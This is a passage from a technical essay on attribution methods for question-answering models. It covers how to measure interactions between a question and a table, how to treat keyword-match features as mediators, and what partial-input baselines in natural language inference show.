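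The researcher still has to decide what belongs in the group. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases and partly overlapping passages are a matter of degree. Some overlap may also lie outside the target group. If the table's title already mentions gold medals, the words "gold medals" in the question may add little while the table is in place, and so receive a low score. The researcher can't move the title into the question's group, because the context must keep its actual values. The low score is correct for this table, but it means only that the title made those words unnecessary.

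## What happens when the two groups work together?

In the running example, the question's effect is 0.50 with the actual table and 0.05 with a blank one. The difference, 0.45, is the interaction between the two groups. Written out with all four cases, the calculation is

F(q, t) − F(q, t₀) − F(q₀, t) + F(q₀, t₀) = 0.90 − 0.15 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.45.

Starting from the table also gives 0.45, because the table's effect is 0.75 with the question and 0.30 without it. The total rise of 0.80 is therefore the sum of 0.05 from the question alone, 0.30 from the table alone, and 0.45 that appears only when both are present.

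Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that this is the only way to split a model's output into individual and joint effects that meets four modest conditions. Two of these are completeness and the condition that an input that doesn't affect the output has no part in any joint effect. Once we have chosen the blanks, the size of the interaction is fixed, but how much of it to credit to the question is a matter of convention.

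### How each convention divides the 0.45

| Convention | Question | Table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question scored with the table in place, table scored with the question blank | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Question scored with the table blank, table scored with the question in place | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.80 |
| Each scored with the other in place | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
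| Each scored with the other blank | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Fixed-context attribution includes the whole interaction in the question's score, while measuring the question with a blank context leaves the interaction out. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two groups because it averages what the question adds when it comes first (0.05) and when it comes second (0.50), which gives the question 0.275.

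Fixing each group in turn counts the interaction twice, so the two effects add up to 1.25, which is 0.45 more than the total change of 0.80. Rescaling the effects to add up to 0.80 would divide the interaction in a way that nothing about the model justifies. The question's effect would become 0.32, including 0.27 of the interaction, and the table's would become 0.48, including 0.18.

The error goes the other way when either group is enough by itself. Suppose the model has memorized the answer from its training data, so that the question alone gives a probability of 0.80 and the table alone also gives 0.80. Both together give 0.90, and leaving both blank gives 0.10, so the interaction is −0.60. Each group adds 0.10 when the other is in place, so the two effects add up to 0.20, while the total rise is 0.80.

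The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output, so any report of an interaction has to state the scale. If the actual question and table together gave 0.60 instead of 0.90 in the running example, the question would multiply the probability by 1.5 with or without the table. The interaction would then be 0.15 in probabilities but zero in log-probabilities.

### Which words work with which parts of the context?

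One number for two groups doesn't identify the words and cells that produced it. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose, extends the Shapley value to pairs of inputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values. The index scores each single input by its effect when everything else is blank. For a pair i and j, it uses the same four-case calculation as above,

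v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

where S contains the inputs that come before both i and j in a random order, and it averages the result over all orders. The scores of all single inputs and all pairs add up to the total change in output. If we treat the question and the table as one input each, the scores are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45.

Adding up pairs can miss part of an effect that needs more than two inputs. Suppose "most", "gold" and the gold column together raise the output by 0.45, but have no effect unless all three are present. The index divides this equally among the three pairs, so each gets 0.15. One of these pairs is the two question words, so the pairs linking the question to the table add up to only 0.30. It is safer to calculate the interaction between the whole groups directly from the four cases.

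Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to QANet, a network that answers questions about passages. In one of their examples, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the passage. In another, "total touchdowns" in the question matched the same topic in the passage. They note that the 2018 study could identify important question words but not the passage words they matched. They don't measure how often the matches were correct.

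Like Baseline Shapley, the index requires the output for every subset of the inputs, so a question and passage totaling 30 words would take over a billion runs of the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues so used integrated gradients to select a few influential words first, then calculated interactions among those. This could miss a pair of words whose joint effect cancels their individual effects, because both words might then have scores near zero.

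*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the four-case calculation to pairs of one image patch and one word. It blanks random sets of the other patches and words and averages the results, which gives a map of the image for each word. For an image of 49 patches, a laptop took 17.5 seconds per example using 32 random sets and 70 seconds using 128.

MultiSHAP uses an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, which lacks completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this index gives each pair half of a three-way effect, so in the example with "most", "gold" and the column, the three pairs' scores would add up to 0.675 instead of 0.45. MultiSHAP's scores can therefore show where interactions occur, but they don't divide up the model's output.

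Wang and Wang found some negative interactions. The model correctly answered "Are both dogs white?" about a picture with one brown dog, although only 41% of the total interaction strength was positive. It incorrectly answered a question about the colour of a bottle top, where 62% was positive, so positive interactions don't indicate a correct answer. Wang and Wang interpret the negative interactions in the dog example as suppression of misleading evidence, but under their definition a negative interaction can also mean that two inputs are redundant.

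Across 500 examples from the visual question-answering dataset VQAv2, the positive share averaged 52%. This is little evidence that the model balances positive and negative interactions, because random errors in the estimates would push the share toward 50% whatever the model did. Repeating the calculation with mismatched pictures and questions would provide a baseline.

### Interactions from gradients

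Integrated Hessians, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application scores each input. Each score is itself a function of all the inputs, so the second application can calculate how much every other input contributed to it. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ [∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

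where the second derivative is the rate at which the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. If the baseline keeps the table intact, xⱼ − xⱼ′ is zero for every cell, and so is every score for a word and a cell. Fixed-context attribution cannot detect the interaction it assigns to the question. That takes a baseline in which the table is blank as well.

Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A smaller network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation.

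They also studied a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, the output returns to its baseline level, and integrated gradients gives the same scores as when both are off. Integrated Hessians, however, finds a negative interaction between the two inputs. Using integrated gradients to preselect inputs would discard inputs like these.

Many networks are made of straight-line pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace the function that causes this with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. Their method was slower than its competitors when there were few inputs but faster when there were many. They estimated that even a sampled approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

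The scores satisfy completeness, but they give a pair only part of its joint effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for a model that multiplies two inputs, Integrated Hessians assigns half of the product to the pair and a quarter to each input as an individual effect, although neither input does anything alone. If the model in the running example were 0.10 + 0.05q + 0.30t + 0.45qt, with q and t equal to 1 when present, the reported interaction would be 0.225 rather than 0.45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by assigning the effects of single inputs and pairs directly and using Integrated Hessians only for effects that involve three or more inputs.

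Butler and colleagues extend the repeated attribution to three or more inputs. They also show that an input's ordinary integrated-gradients score is the sum of its second-order scores, including its score with itself. In the formula above, with an all-blank baseline, the question scores 0.1625 with itself and 0.1125 for its half of the reported interaction, which again add up to 0.275. In a test on data from a known formula with products of two and three inputs, the method recovered which inputs acted together. With 30 inputs, the number of scores grows from 900 for pairs to 27,000 for triples.

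Second-order attribution becomes simpler for a model that compares two texts, as many search systems do. Such a model turns a query q into one list of numbers, f(q), and a document d into another, g(d). Its output is their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. With q₀ and d₀ for blank texts, the interaction is

F(q, d) − F(q, d₀) − F(q₀, d) + F(q₀, d₀) = [f(q) − f(q₀)] · [g(d) − g(d₀)].

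We can apply integrated gradients to every number in f(q), which splits the first bracket into one list uᵢ for each query word. Doing the same for the document gives a list vⱼ for each of its words. The score of a pair of words is then uᵢ · vⱼ. These scores add up exactly to the interaction, and computing them requires no second derivatives. It does require a separate gradient calculation for every number in the two lists, often several hundred, at each step along the line.

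If a blank text is represented by a list of zeros, neither text has an effect on its own, and the model's entire output comes from their interaction. A query and document with a similarity of 0.80 then each have a fixed-context effect of 0.80. Single-word scores can still rank the words in the query, but only pair scores connect them to words in the document. The shortcut doesn't work for a model such as QANet, which combines the two texts before its last step.

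### Does an interaction make a good score?

*How does this interaction affect me?* argues that an interaction score alone doesn't show whether two inputs together raise or lower a prediction. Suppose a review contains both "bad" and "awful". Each word makes the predicted sentiment more negative, but the second adds less once the first is there, so their interaction is positive. A reader who sees a positive score beside "bad" and "awful" would probably think the model had misunderstood the words.

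The alternative in that paper, Archipelago, uses interactions only to decide which inputs belong together. It makes the four-case calculation twice for each pair, once with all other inputs present and once with them blank, which takes a number of runs proportional to the square of the number of inputs. After merging overlapping pairs into sets, it scores each set by

output with only that set present − output with everything blank.

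The question alone would have an effect of 0.05, measured with a blank table. But if Archipelago detected the interaction between the question and the table, it would merge them and report 0.80 for the two together.

*How does this interaction affect me?* compared each method's highest and lowest scores with people's ratings of phrases in film reviews. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago's scores, 0.64 for the drop in output when the phrase was deleted from the full review, and 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index. People rated each phrase's own sentiment, which favors a method that presents the phrase alone, as Archipelago does. The lower correlation for deletion, which measures the phrase's effect with its context fixed, therefore may not count against keeping the context.

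Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to recognise artificial languages until they made no errors, then checked whether each method found the interactions that the grammar required. In one language, every opening bracket needed a closing bracket of the same type in the right place. The table gives the average rank of the matching bracket, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0.5.

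| Method | Brackets replaced by zeros | Brackets replaced by the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the pair from the full string | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Here the fixed-context effect of the pair did best and Archipelago did worst, the reverse of the result for film reviews. A likely reason is that whether a string is well formed depends on the whole string, so two brackets in an otherwise blank string give the network little information.

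The choice of replacement mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Exchanging round and square brackets works well because the baseline is then also a well-formed string, but Jumelet and Zuidema point out that the equivalent for ordinary language is unclear. They also tested a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, using the grammatical links between words as the expected interactions. Zeros were among the better replacements there, so an interaction score that works in one setting may fail in another.

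### What accuracy does a model lose without interactions?

The methods so far explain single predictions. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measure how much interactions help a model give correct answers across a dataset. For questions and tables, their method replaces F(q, t) with

average of F(q, T) over all tables + average of F(Q, t) over all questions − average over all pairs.

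This removes everything that depends on the combination of question and table. Hessel and Lee prove that the result approximates the model's output at least as closely, in squared error over all the pairs, as any other sum of one score for the question and one for the table.

Suppose a model is asked which country won the most gold medals and which won the most silver in each of two tables. In the first table, Norway won the most gold and Germany the most silver. In the second, Germany won the most gold and Norway the most silver. The model's output is 1 when it favours Norway and −1 when it favours Germany, so the correct outputs for the first and second tables are 1 and −1 for the gold question, and −1 and 1 for the silver question. These outputs average to zero for each question and for each table, so the replacement returns zero in all four cases and cannot choose a country.

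Hessel and Lee applied this to LXMERT, a vision-language model, with images in place of tables. The replacement uses the same trained model, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing the interactions.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy without interactions | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Both datasets were balanced so that neither the question nor the image alone would be enough to answer correctly. The 30-point drop on VQA 2.0 is the net gain from interactions, meaning the questions the model got right because of them minus those it got wrong because of them. It doesn't measure the size of the interactions, because an interaction can greatly change an answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first.

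Nobody had balanced the data in this way for seven other tasks, such as predicting the sentiment of tweets with pictures. Removing the interactions on these tasks often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even when a network capable of using them had done better than a simple linear model. Hessel and Lee's results suggest that such an improvement usually comes from making better use of the image and the text separately, although researchers often take it as a sign that the network combines them.

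The method needs the output for every question with every image, which is 250,000 runs for 500 examples. Most of these pairs don't belong together, so they raise the same problem of unfamiliar inputs as the random questions in the previous section. The method also requires the same set of possible answers for every pair. LXMERT meets this requirement because it chooses from a fixed list, but the answer to a table question is often a cell that no other table contains. One could still apply the method to Neural Programmer's choice among 15 operations.

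### Should the question get the whole interaction?

The argument for crediting the joint effect to the question is that the table is already there, so the user can change only the question. The Shapley value of 0.275 includes an order in which the question arrives before the table, which never happens for this user, so the fixed-context effect of 0.50 is more relevant.

Two very different models can both give the question an influence of 0.50. In the running example, the question has almost no effect without the table. Another model might have probabilities of 0.10 with both inputs blank, 0.60 with the question alone, 0.40 with the table alone and 0.90 with both. The question again adds 0.50 when the table is present, but it adds the same amount when the table is blank, so the interaction is zero. This second model may have learned that questions about gold medals often have this country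 as their answer. People who test question-answering systems usually want to know which kind of model they have, but they can't tell from any score whose baseline keeps the table.

This is a good reason to report the interaction separately. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that no method has every desirable property and that the choice should depend on the goal. For whole groups, there is little need to choose, because four runs of the model give all four probabilities, and a reader can calculate any of the scores from them.

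The interaction is less certain than the fixed-context effect, though, because it also depends on the model's output when the table is blank. If the model gave 0.35 instead of 0.15 for the question alone, the interaction would fall from 0.45 to 0.25, while the fixed-context effect would stay at 0.50. Repeating the calculation with other replacements, such as tables on unrelated subjects, would show how much of the 0.45 comes from using a blank table.

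## What if an input is computed from both groups, as a keyword match is?

Many systems compare the question with the table before the neural network runs, and give the network the result as an extra input. For example, a flag may record that the word "gold" in the question is also the name of a column. This kind of input, called a matching feature, depends on both groups, so holding the table fixed doesn't determine its value. A researcher who empties the question could leave the flag on, because the table hasn't changed, or turn it off, because an empty question matches nothing. These two choices can give very different figures for the question's influence.

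### Matching in Neural Programmer

Neural Programmer, the table system in the 2018 study, uses matches between the question and the table in several places.

| Matching input | What it marks | Where the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Markers called tm_token and cm_token | The question matches a table entry or a column name | Among the question words |
| Lists of numbers called tm and cm | Which columns have a matching entry or a matching name | In the choice of a column |
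| Output of the "select" operation | Each cell whose text appears in the question | In the choice of rows |

The "select" operation connects a name in the question to a row. For "what was claudia roll's time?", the program uses "select" on the column of swimmers and then "print" on the column of times. Neelakantan and colleagues report that the system used "select" in 66.7% of the questions it answered correctly. They anonymize the matched phrases to keep the network from memorizing particular names. If the question named another swimmer from the same table, the network would therefore probably choose the same program, but the answer would change because "select" would mark a different row. Mudrakarta and colleagues scored words by their influence on the choice of operations and columns, so their scores leave out this effect of the name.

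The system needs keyword matches to choose a column because people often mention an entry without naming its column. For "what is the total number of runner-ups listed on the chart?", it correctly chose the column "outcome". "Outcome" was so rare in the training data that the network received it as an unknown word, so the column's name can hardly have guided the choice. Presumably the column's cells contained the phrase "runner-up".

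When Neelakantan and colleagues left out the feature that marks columns with a matching entry, accuracy on 2,831 development questions fell from 34.1% to 31.1%, or by about 85 questions, whereas leaving out the anonymization lowered it only to 33.7%. The three-point drop probably understates how much the system relies on matches, since "select" was presumably still available and a network trained without the feature may learn to partly compensate. The feature marked matching entries, not matching names, so it probably corresponds to tm. There is no comparable figure for cm, which has the largest score in the gold-medals example.

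### Can cell contents influence the program in any other way?

In the original design by Neelakantan and colleagues, the network makes two choices at each step:

operation probabilities = softmax(U tanh(W₁[q; h]))

column probabilities = softmax(P tanh(W₂[q; h]))

Here q is a list of numbers that represents the question, h is a record of the operations and columns chosen so far, and W₁ and W₂ are weights the network learns in training. U contains a list of numbers for every operation, and P contains one for every column name. The function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

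Neither formula includes cell values. The version for WikiTableQuestions adds another summary of the question to both choices and the match feature to the choice of column, but no cell values. According to the published design, cells can therefore influence the program only through matches. A match may change the question by adding a marker or anonymizing a phrase. It may also change the choice of column and, through the record h, later operations.

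When the question is empty and there are no matches, the cells can't influence the program, so holding the table fixed only means holding its column names fixed. The cells still determine the answer when the program runs.

### Three treatments of the match

Consider a small model in which the words and the match each add something to the answer's probability:

F = 0.1 + 0.2w + 0.6m

where w is 1 if the question's words are present and 0 if they are blank, and m is 1 if the question matches a column and 0 otherwise. With the actual question and table, F is 0.9.

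| Treatment of the match when the question is removed | Output | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute it, which gives m = 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 for the question |
| Hold it at m = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 for the question |
| Set it to 0 and score it separately | 0.1 | 0.2 for the words and 0.6 for the match |

A user of the whole system would see the 0.8 change, since deleting a question also removes its matches. The 0.2 comes from an input that could never occur, a match between a column and an empty question. It is still useful for finding out what the network got from the words beyond the match. Separate scores provide both pieces of information, but a reader who sees only the word scores may mistake 0.2 for the influence of the whole question.

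The match depends on the table as much as on the question. Blanking the table also sets m to 0, which lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3. The four-case calculation of the previous section gives an interaction of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so everything the match contributes is an interaction between the question and the table. However, F adds w and m, so a method that looks for interactions among the network's inputs, such as Integrated Hessians, finds none here, because the question and the table are compared before the network runs. Measuring the interaction requires blanking the question and the table themselves and recomputing the match each time.

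### Direct and indirect effects

The same problem arises in the study of causes. A drug may improve a patient's health both directly and by lowering blood pressure, which is called a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl notes that we can measure a direct effect by holding the mediators constant, but that holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect in a nonlinear model. Pearl therefore defines effects along chosen paths without fixing the variables on the other paths.

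For a table system, the question is the cause and the match is the mediator, while the table stays fixed. A later paper with the same main title, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), states Pearl's definitions as formulas. With F(w, m) for the output, they become:

- total effect: F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), where the match changes along with the question
- controlled direct effect: F(1, m) − F(0, m), where the researcher holds the match at a chosen value
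- natural direct effect: F(1, 0) − F(0, 0), where the match keeps the value it has without the question
- natural indirect effect: F(0, 1) − F(0, 0), where the match changes as if the question were present, but the words stay blank

In the model above, the natural direct effect of 0.2 and the indirect effect of 0.6 add up to the total of 0.8 because the formula contains no joint effect of w and m. The table compares this model with one in which the words are more useful when there is a match.

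| Measure | F = 0.1 + 0.2w + 0.6m | F = 0.1 + 0.2w + 0.2m + 0.4wm |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect with the match on | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect with the match off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Indirect effect | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, words and match | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

With the joint term, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.4, because neither includes the part that needs both the words and the match. Integrated gradients divides that part equally between the two, so its separate scores don't always equal the direct and indirect effects. A statement about the influence of the words "with the match held fixed" also needs to specify the match's value, because the influence here is 0.6 with the match on and 0.2 with it off.

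In medicine, nobody can observe a patient who takes a drug while their blood pressure stays as it would have been without the drug, so Pearl had to establish when data allow us to estimate such effects. With a neural network, the researcher can set both inputs directly, but the network's response to them may not be meaningful. Questions without a match are fairly common, since people often use different words from the table, but a match without any question words never occurs in the training data. Switching off the match is therefore likely to give a more reliable result than keeping it on with an empty question.

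### The match in the gold-medals question

Mudrakarta and colleagues set the tm and cm lists to zero when they emptied the question, and scored each list separately. Recomputing the matches would also give zeros, because an empty question matches nothing, so the scores add up to a total effect. Their scores for the operation "first", which replaced the baseline's "max", were as follows.

| Input | Score for "first" |
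|---|---|
| gold | 0.98 |
| most | −0.62 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| which | −0.21 |
| the | −0.09 |
| **Sum of the seven words** | **−0.87** |
| cm_token, the column-match marker | −0.10 |
| tm, the columns with a matching entry | 0.00 |
| cm, the columns with a matching name | 1.96 |
| **Sum of all inputs** | **0.99** |

Mudrakarta and colleagues don't give the two sums. Both sums come from adding scores rounded to two decimal places, so the sum for the words could be off by up to 0.035 and the sum for all inputs by up to 0.05.

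Mudrakarta and colleagues call "gold" a trigger for "first", and it is the only word with a positive score. But the words as a group have a negative score, and the score for cm is about twice the whole change. These figures support the claim that the question and its matches together led the network to choose "first", but not that the words did so apart from the matches.

The 1.96 may not be due to the word "gold" alone, either. The table had columns named "gold" and "nation", and the question contains both words, so cm presumably marked both columns. The published scores give one number for all the columns together. If much of the 1.96 came from the match with "nation", calling "gold" the trigger would overstate its importance.

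The network uses cm to choose columns, but the record of earlier choices can explain why cm has the highest score for an operation. In the first two steps, the network chose the gold column, whereas with the baseline it chose the bronze column. The operations in those steps, "reset" and "previous", don't use a column, so the change didn't affect which rows were selected, but it did enter the record that the network used to choose the third operation. Mudrakarta and colleagues assigned zero scores to choices that don't affect the answer, and this rule may have hidden the step through which the match had its influence.

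Since the whole change is about 0.99, the probability of "first" must have risen from almost 0 to almost 1. Removing the words from the actual input could hardly raise it further, so the −0.87 also doesn't represent a fall in probability. A simplified model shows how such scores can arise. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing "first" and the probability of not choosing it. Suppose the log-odds are −5 for the baseline, the words lower them by 10, and the match raises them by 20, which gives 5 for the actual input.

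| Words | Match | Log-odds | Probability of "first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | −5 | 0.007 |
| Present | Absent | −15 | Less than 0.001 |
| Absent | Present | 15 | More than 0.999 |
| Present | Present | 5 | 0.993 |

Integrated gradients divides the change in probability in proportion to the changes in log-odds. It assigns −0.99 to the words and 1.97 to the match, close to the published scores of −0.97 for the words with their marker and 1.96 for cm. Yet removing the words and keeping the match changes the probability by less than 0.01, while removing the match and keeping the words lowers it by 0.99. The words lower the probability of "first" all along the line from the baseline to the input, but the match raises it by more.

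Neural Programmer may not work like this simplified model, and two more runs would show whether it does. One would keep the words and set the match lists to zero, and the other would empty the question and keep the lists. To test "gold", one could delete only that word, recompute the matches, and see whether the network still chooses "first".

### Matches in other systems

Some networks that read passages receive a flag for every passage word that also occurs in the question. If the software stores these flags with the passage, a researcher who empties the question but leaves the passage data unchanged will accidentally keep the flags. In Neural Programmer, the match markers are among the question words, so emptying the question removes them. How the data is stored can therefore determine whether an experiment measures the question's direct effect or its total effect.

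Systems that translate questions into database queries often receive links between question words and columns. A link may record that a word and a column name are identical, or only that they are similar. A researcher who deletes a word must also delete its links, or the network will receive a link from a blank position to a column. Separate links make it easier to credit the right word than one score for all matches does. If "gold" scores 0.1 and its link to the gold column scores 0.5, the word and its match together score 0.6. When a match depends on several words, as with a column called "total medals", the researcher still has to decide how to divide the score among them.

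The problem is larger when the question determines what the network reads. Some systems select the part of a table that seems most relevant to the question, and many language model applications use the question to search for documents. Holding the selected documents fixed measures the direct effect of the question on the response. Running the search again with each replacement question measures the total effect, which includes the question's influence on which documents the model receives. An empty question isn't much use for measuring the total effect, because the search may return nothing or an arbitrary set of documents.

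### When the network learns to match by itself

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can take the question and the table as one text. They can use attention to compare the word "gold" in the question with a column name, so nobody needs to supply a flag for the match. The match exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Emptying the question also changes those activations, so the fixed-context effect is automatically a total effect.

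Word scores can differ between two systems that always give the same output. Suppose one system receives a match flag, m, and computes 0.1 + 0.2w + 0.6m. The other computes 0.1 + 0.2w + 0.6wc, where c is 1 if the table contains a column that matches the question. The outputs are identical because m equals wc for any question and table. With the table fixed and a matching column present, integrated gradients gives the words 0.2 in the system with the flag and 0.8 in the other. Higher word scores in a newer system may therefore mean only that the match is now computed inside the network.

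Treating the matching step as part of the model can make the scores comparable. Single-word deletion and Baseline Shapley allow this because the researcher can recompute the matches for every version of the question. Integrated gradients is harder to use this way because it moves each word gradually from blank to present, while a keyword match is either on or off and so has no useful gradient. This would explain why Mudrakarta and colleagues scored the match lists as separate inputs.

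Measuring a direct effect in a transformer requires an intervention on the activations:

1. Run the model on the actual question and table, and save the activations that carry the match.
2. Run it on an empty question of the same length with the same table.
3. During this run, put the saved activations in place of the new ones, and record the probability of the original answer.

If the probability is 0.9 with the actual question, 0.1 with the empty one and 0.7 with the saved activations restored, the direct effect with the match on is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The hard part is finding the activations that carry the match and nothing else. The activations at the gold column may also encode that the question asks for the largest value. Restoring them might raise the probability to 0.85, and the direct effect would appear to be only 0.05. If the researcher misses some of the activations that carry the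 match, the direct effect will appear too large.

We can check this by restoring activations saved from another question that makes the same match, such as "which nation earned the fewest gold medals". If the probability is again about 0.7, the effect probably comes from the match. If it is much lower, the original activations probably also carried other information about the question.

### What to report

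Researchers should name every input computed from both groups and state whether they recomputed it, held it fixed or scored it separately. The main figure for the question should be its total effect with the matches recomputed, because the matches can't exist without the question. Any separate scores for the matching features should appear beside the word scores. For the gold-medals question, the result would read: "With the table unchanged, removing the question and its matches lowered the probability of 'first' by about 0.99. The column-name matches scored 1.96, and the words and their marker together scored −0.97."

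## Can a group be studied by giving the model nothing else?

The methods so far keep the table in place while the question changes. An apparently simpler approach, called a partial-input test, removes the table and measures how well a model does with the question alone. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three experiments that are easy to confuse, shown here for questions and tables.

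| Experiment | Model | Input at test time | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on questions alone | A new one | The question | Clues to the answer in the dataset's questions |
| Blank the table | The original | The question and an empty table | The original model's response to a question without a table |
| Swap the table | The original | The question and another example's table | Whether the original model's output depends on the table |

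Suppose a new model trained only on questions answers 40% of them correctly. The questions must then contain clues to the answers, perhaps because a few countries win most of the medals people ask about. But F is a different model, trained on both inputs. It may have learned the same clues, or it may have learned to read the table because that works more often.

Blanking the table tests the right model and gives F(q, t₀), which is 0.15 in the running example. Elazar and colleagues object that the answer may stay the same because the model ignores the table or because the input is unfamiliar. The 2018 runs with empty questions have the same weakness. Swapping the table at least gives the model a real one, but a mismatched question and table can also be unfamiliar.

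### Hypothesis-only models

The best-known partial-input tests come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis is true given the premise), contradiction (it is false) and neutral (it could be either). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". A model that is given only the hypothesis should have to guess the label.

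In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) took a network that normally encodes both sentences and trained it on hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs, it labelled 69.0% of test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

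The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. For SNLI, crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody", entailments with general words such as "animal", and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, such as running "to catch a stick". Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis labeled 67.0% of examples correctly. If about half of the hypotheses contained a decisive clue, and the classifier guessed a third of the rest correctly, it would get that score.

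Gururangan and colleagues then tested models trained on both sentences. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best of their three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The drop is weak evidence for that, since the hard examples may be harder for other reasons. The 72.7% score also means that the model made considerable use of the premise, because a model that followed the same clues as the classifier would get almost every hard example wrong.

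The same problem affects tables. *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) paired 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes with statements that crowd workers wrote to be true, false or undecidable given the table. On the standard test set, where chance is 33.3%, a large language model trained on the statements alone scored 60.5%, and the same kind of model trained with the real tables scored 74.9%. With a random table in place of each real one, accuracy was 65.1%. A random table can't help with the label, so the extra 4.6 points probably come from differences in training. A score from partial input is therefore only a lower limit on how much that input reveals, because another model might find more clues in it.

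### Shortcuts that need both inputs

A dataset can have shortcuts even when its partial-input score is low. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this with a constructed dataset in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They put one meaningless code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
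|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs once with each label. If the dataset consists of just these nine pairs, a model that sees only one side can't beat chance, while a model that sees both can memorize the table and score 100% without understanding any of the sentences. The shortcut depends entirely on the interaction between the two sides, so Hessel and Lee's additive replacement would also score at chance. A model that needs both inputs may therefore still not combine them in the intended way.

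Feng and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model that received the whole premise. The gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with the extra word, the model correctly predicted contradiction. The training data included similar examples in which children smiled at a camera.

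Feng and colleagues count the extra noun as a shortcut because it looks useless to people. That seems right for "camera", but less so for "train" in another of their examples, where the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The premise describes a toy train, so a person would use the noun as part of the evidence. Some of the 15% may therefore come from legitimate but incomplete information about the premise.

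### Do models trained on both inputs use the shortcuts?

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore the premise by changing it while keeping the hypothesis the same. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she was walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and in the new one she was riding it through the Sahara.

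A model that ignores the premise must give the same label before and after such an edit, so if it got the original right, it will get the edited version wrong. RoBERTa-base, a language model the researchers had trained on unedited SNLI examples, did much better, with an average accuracy of 73% over the six kinds of label change (50 examples of each). Its accuracy was about 75% on 300 examples from a related task, judging whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis.

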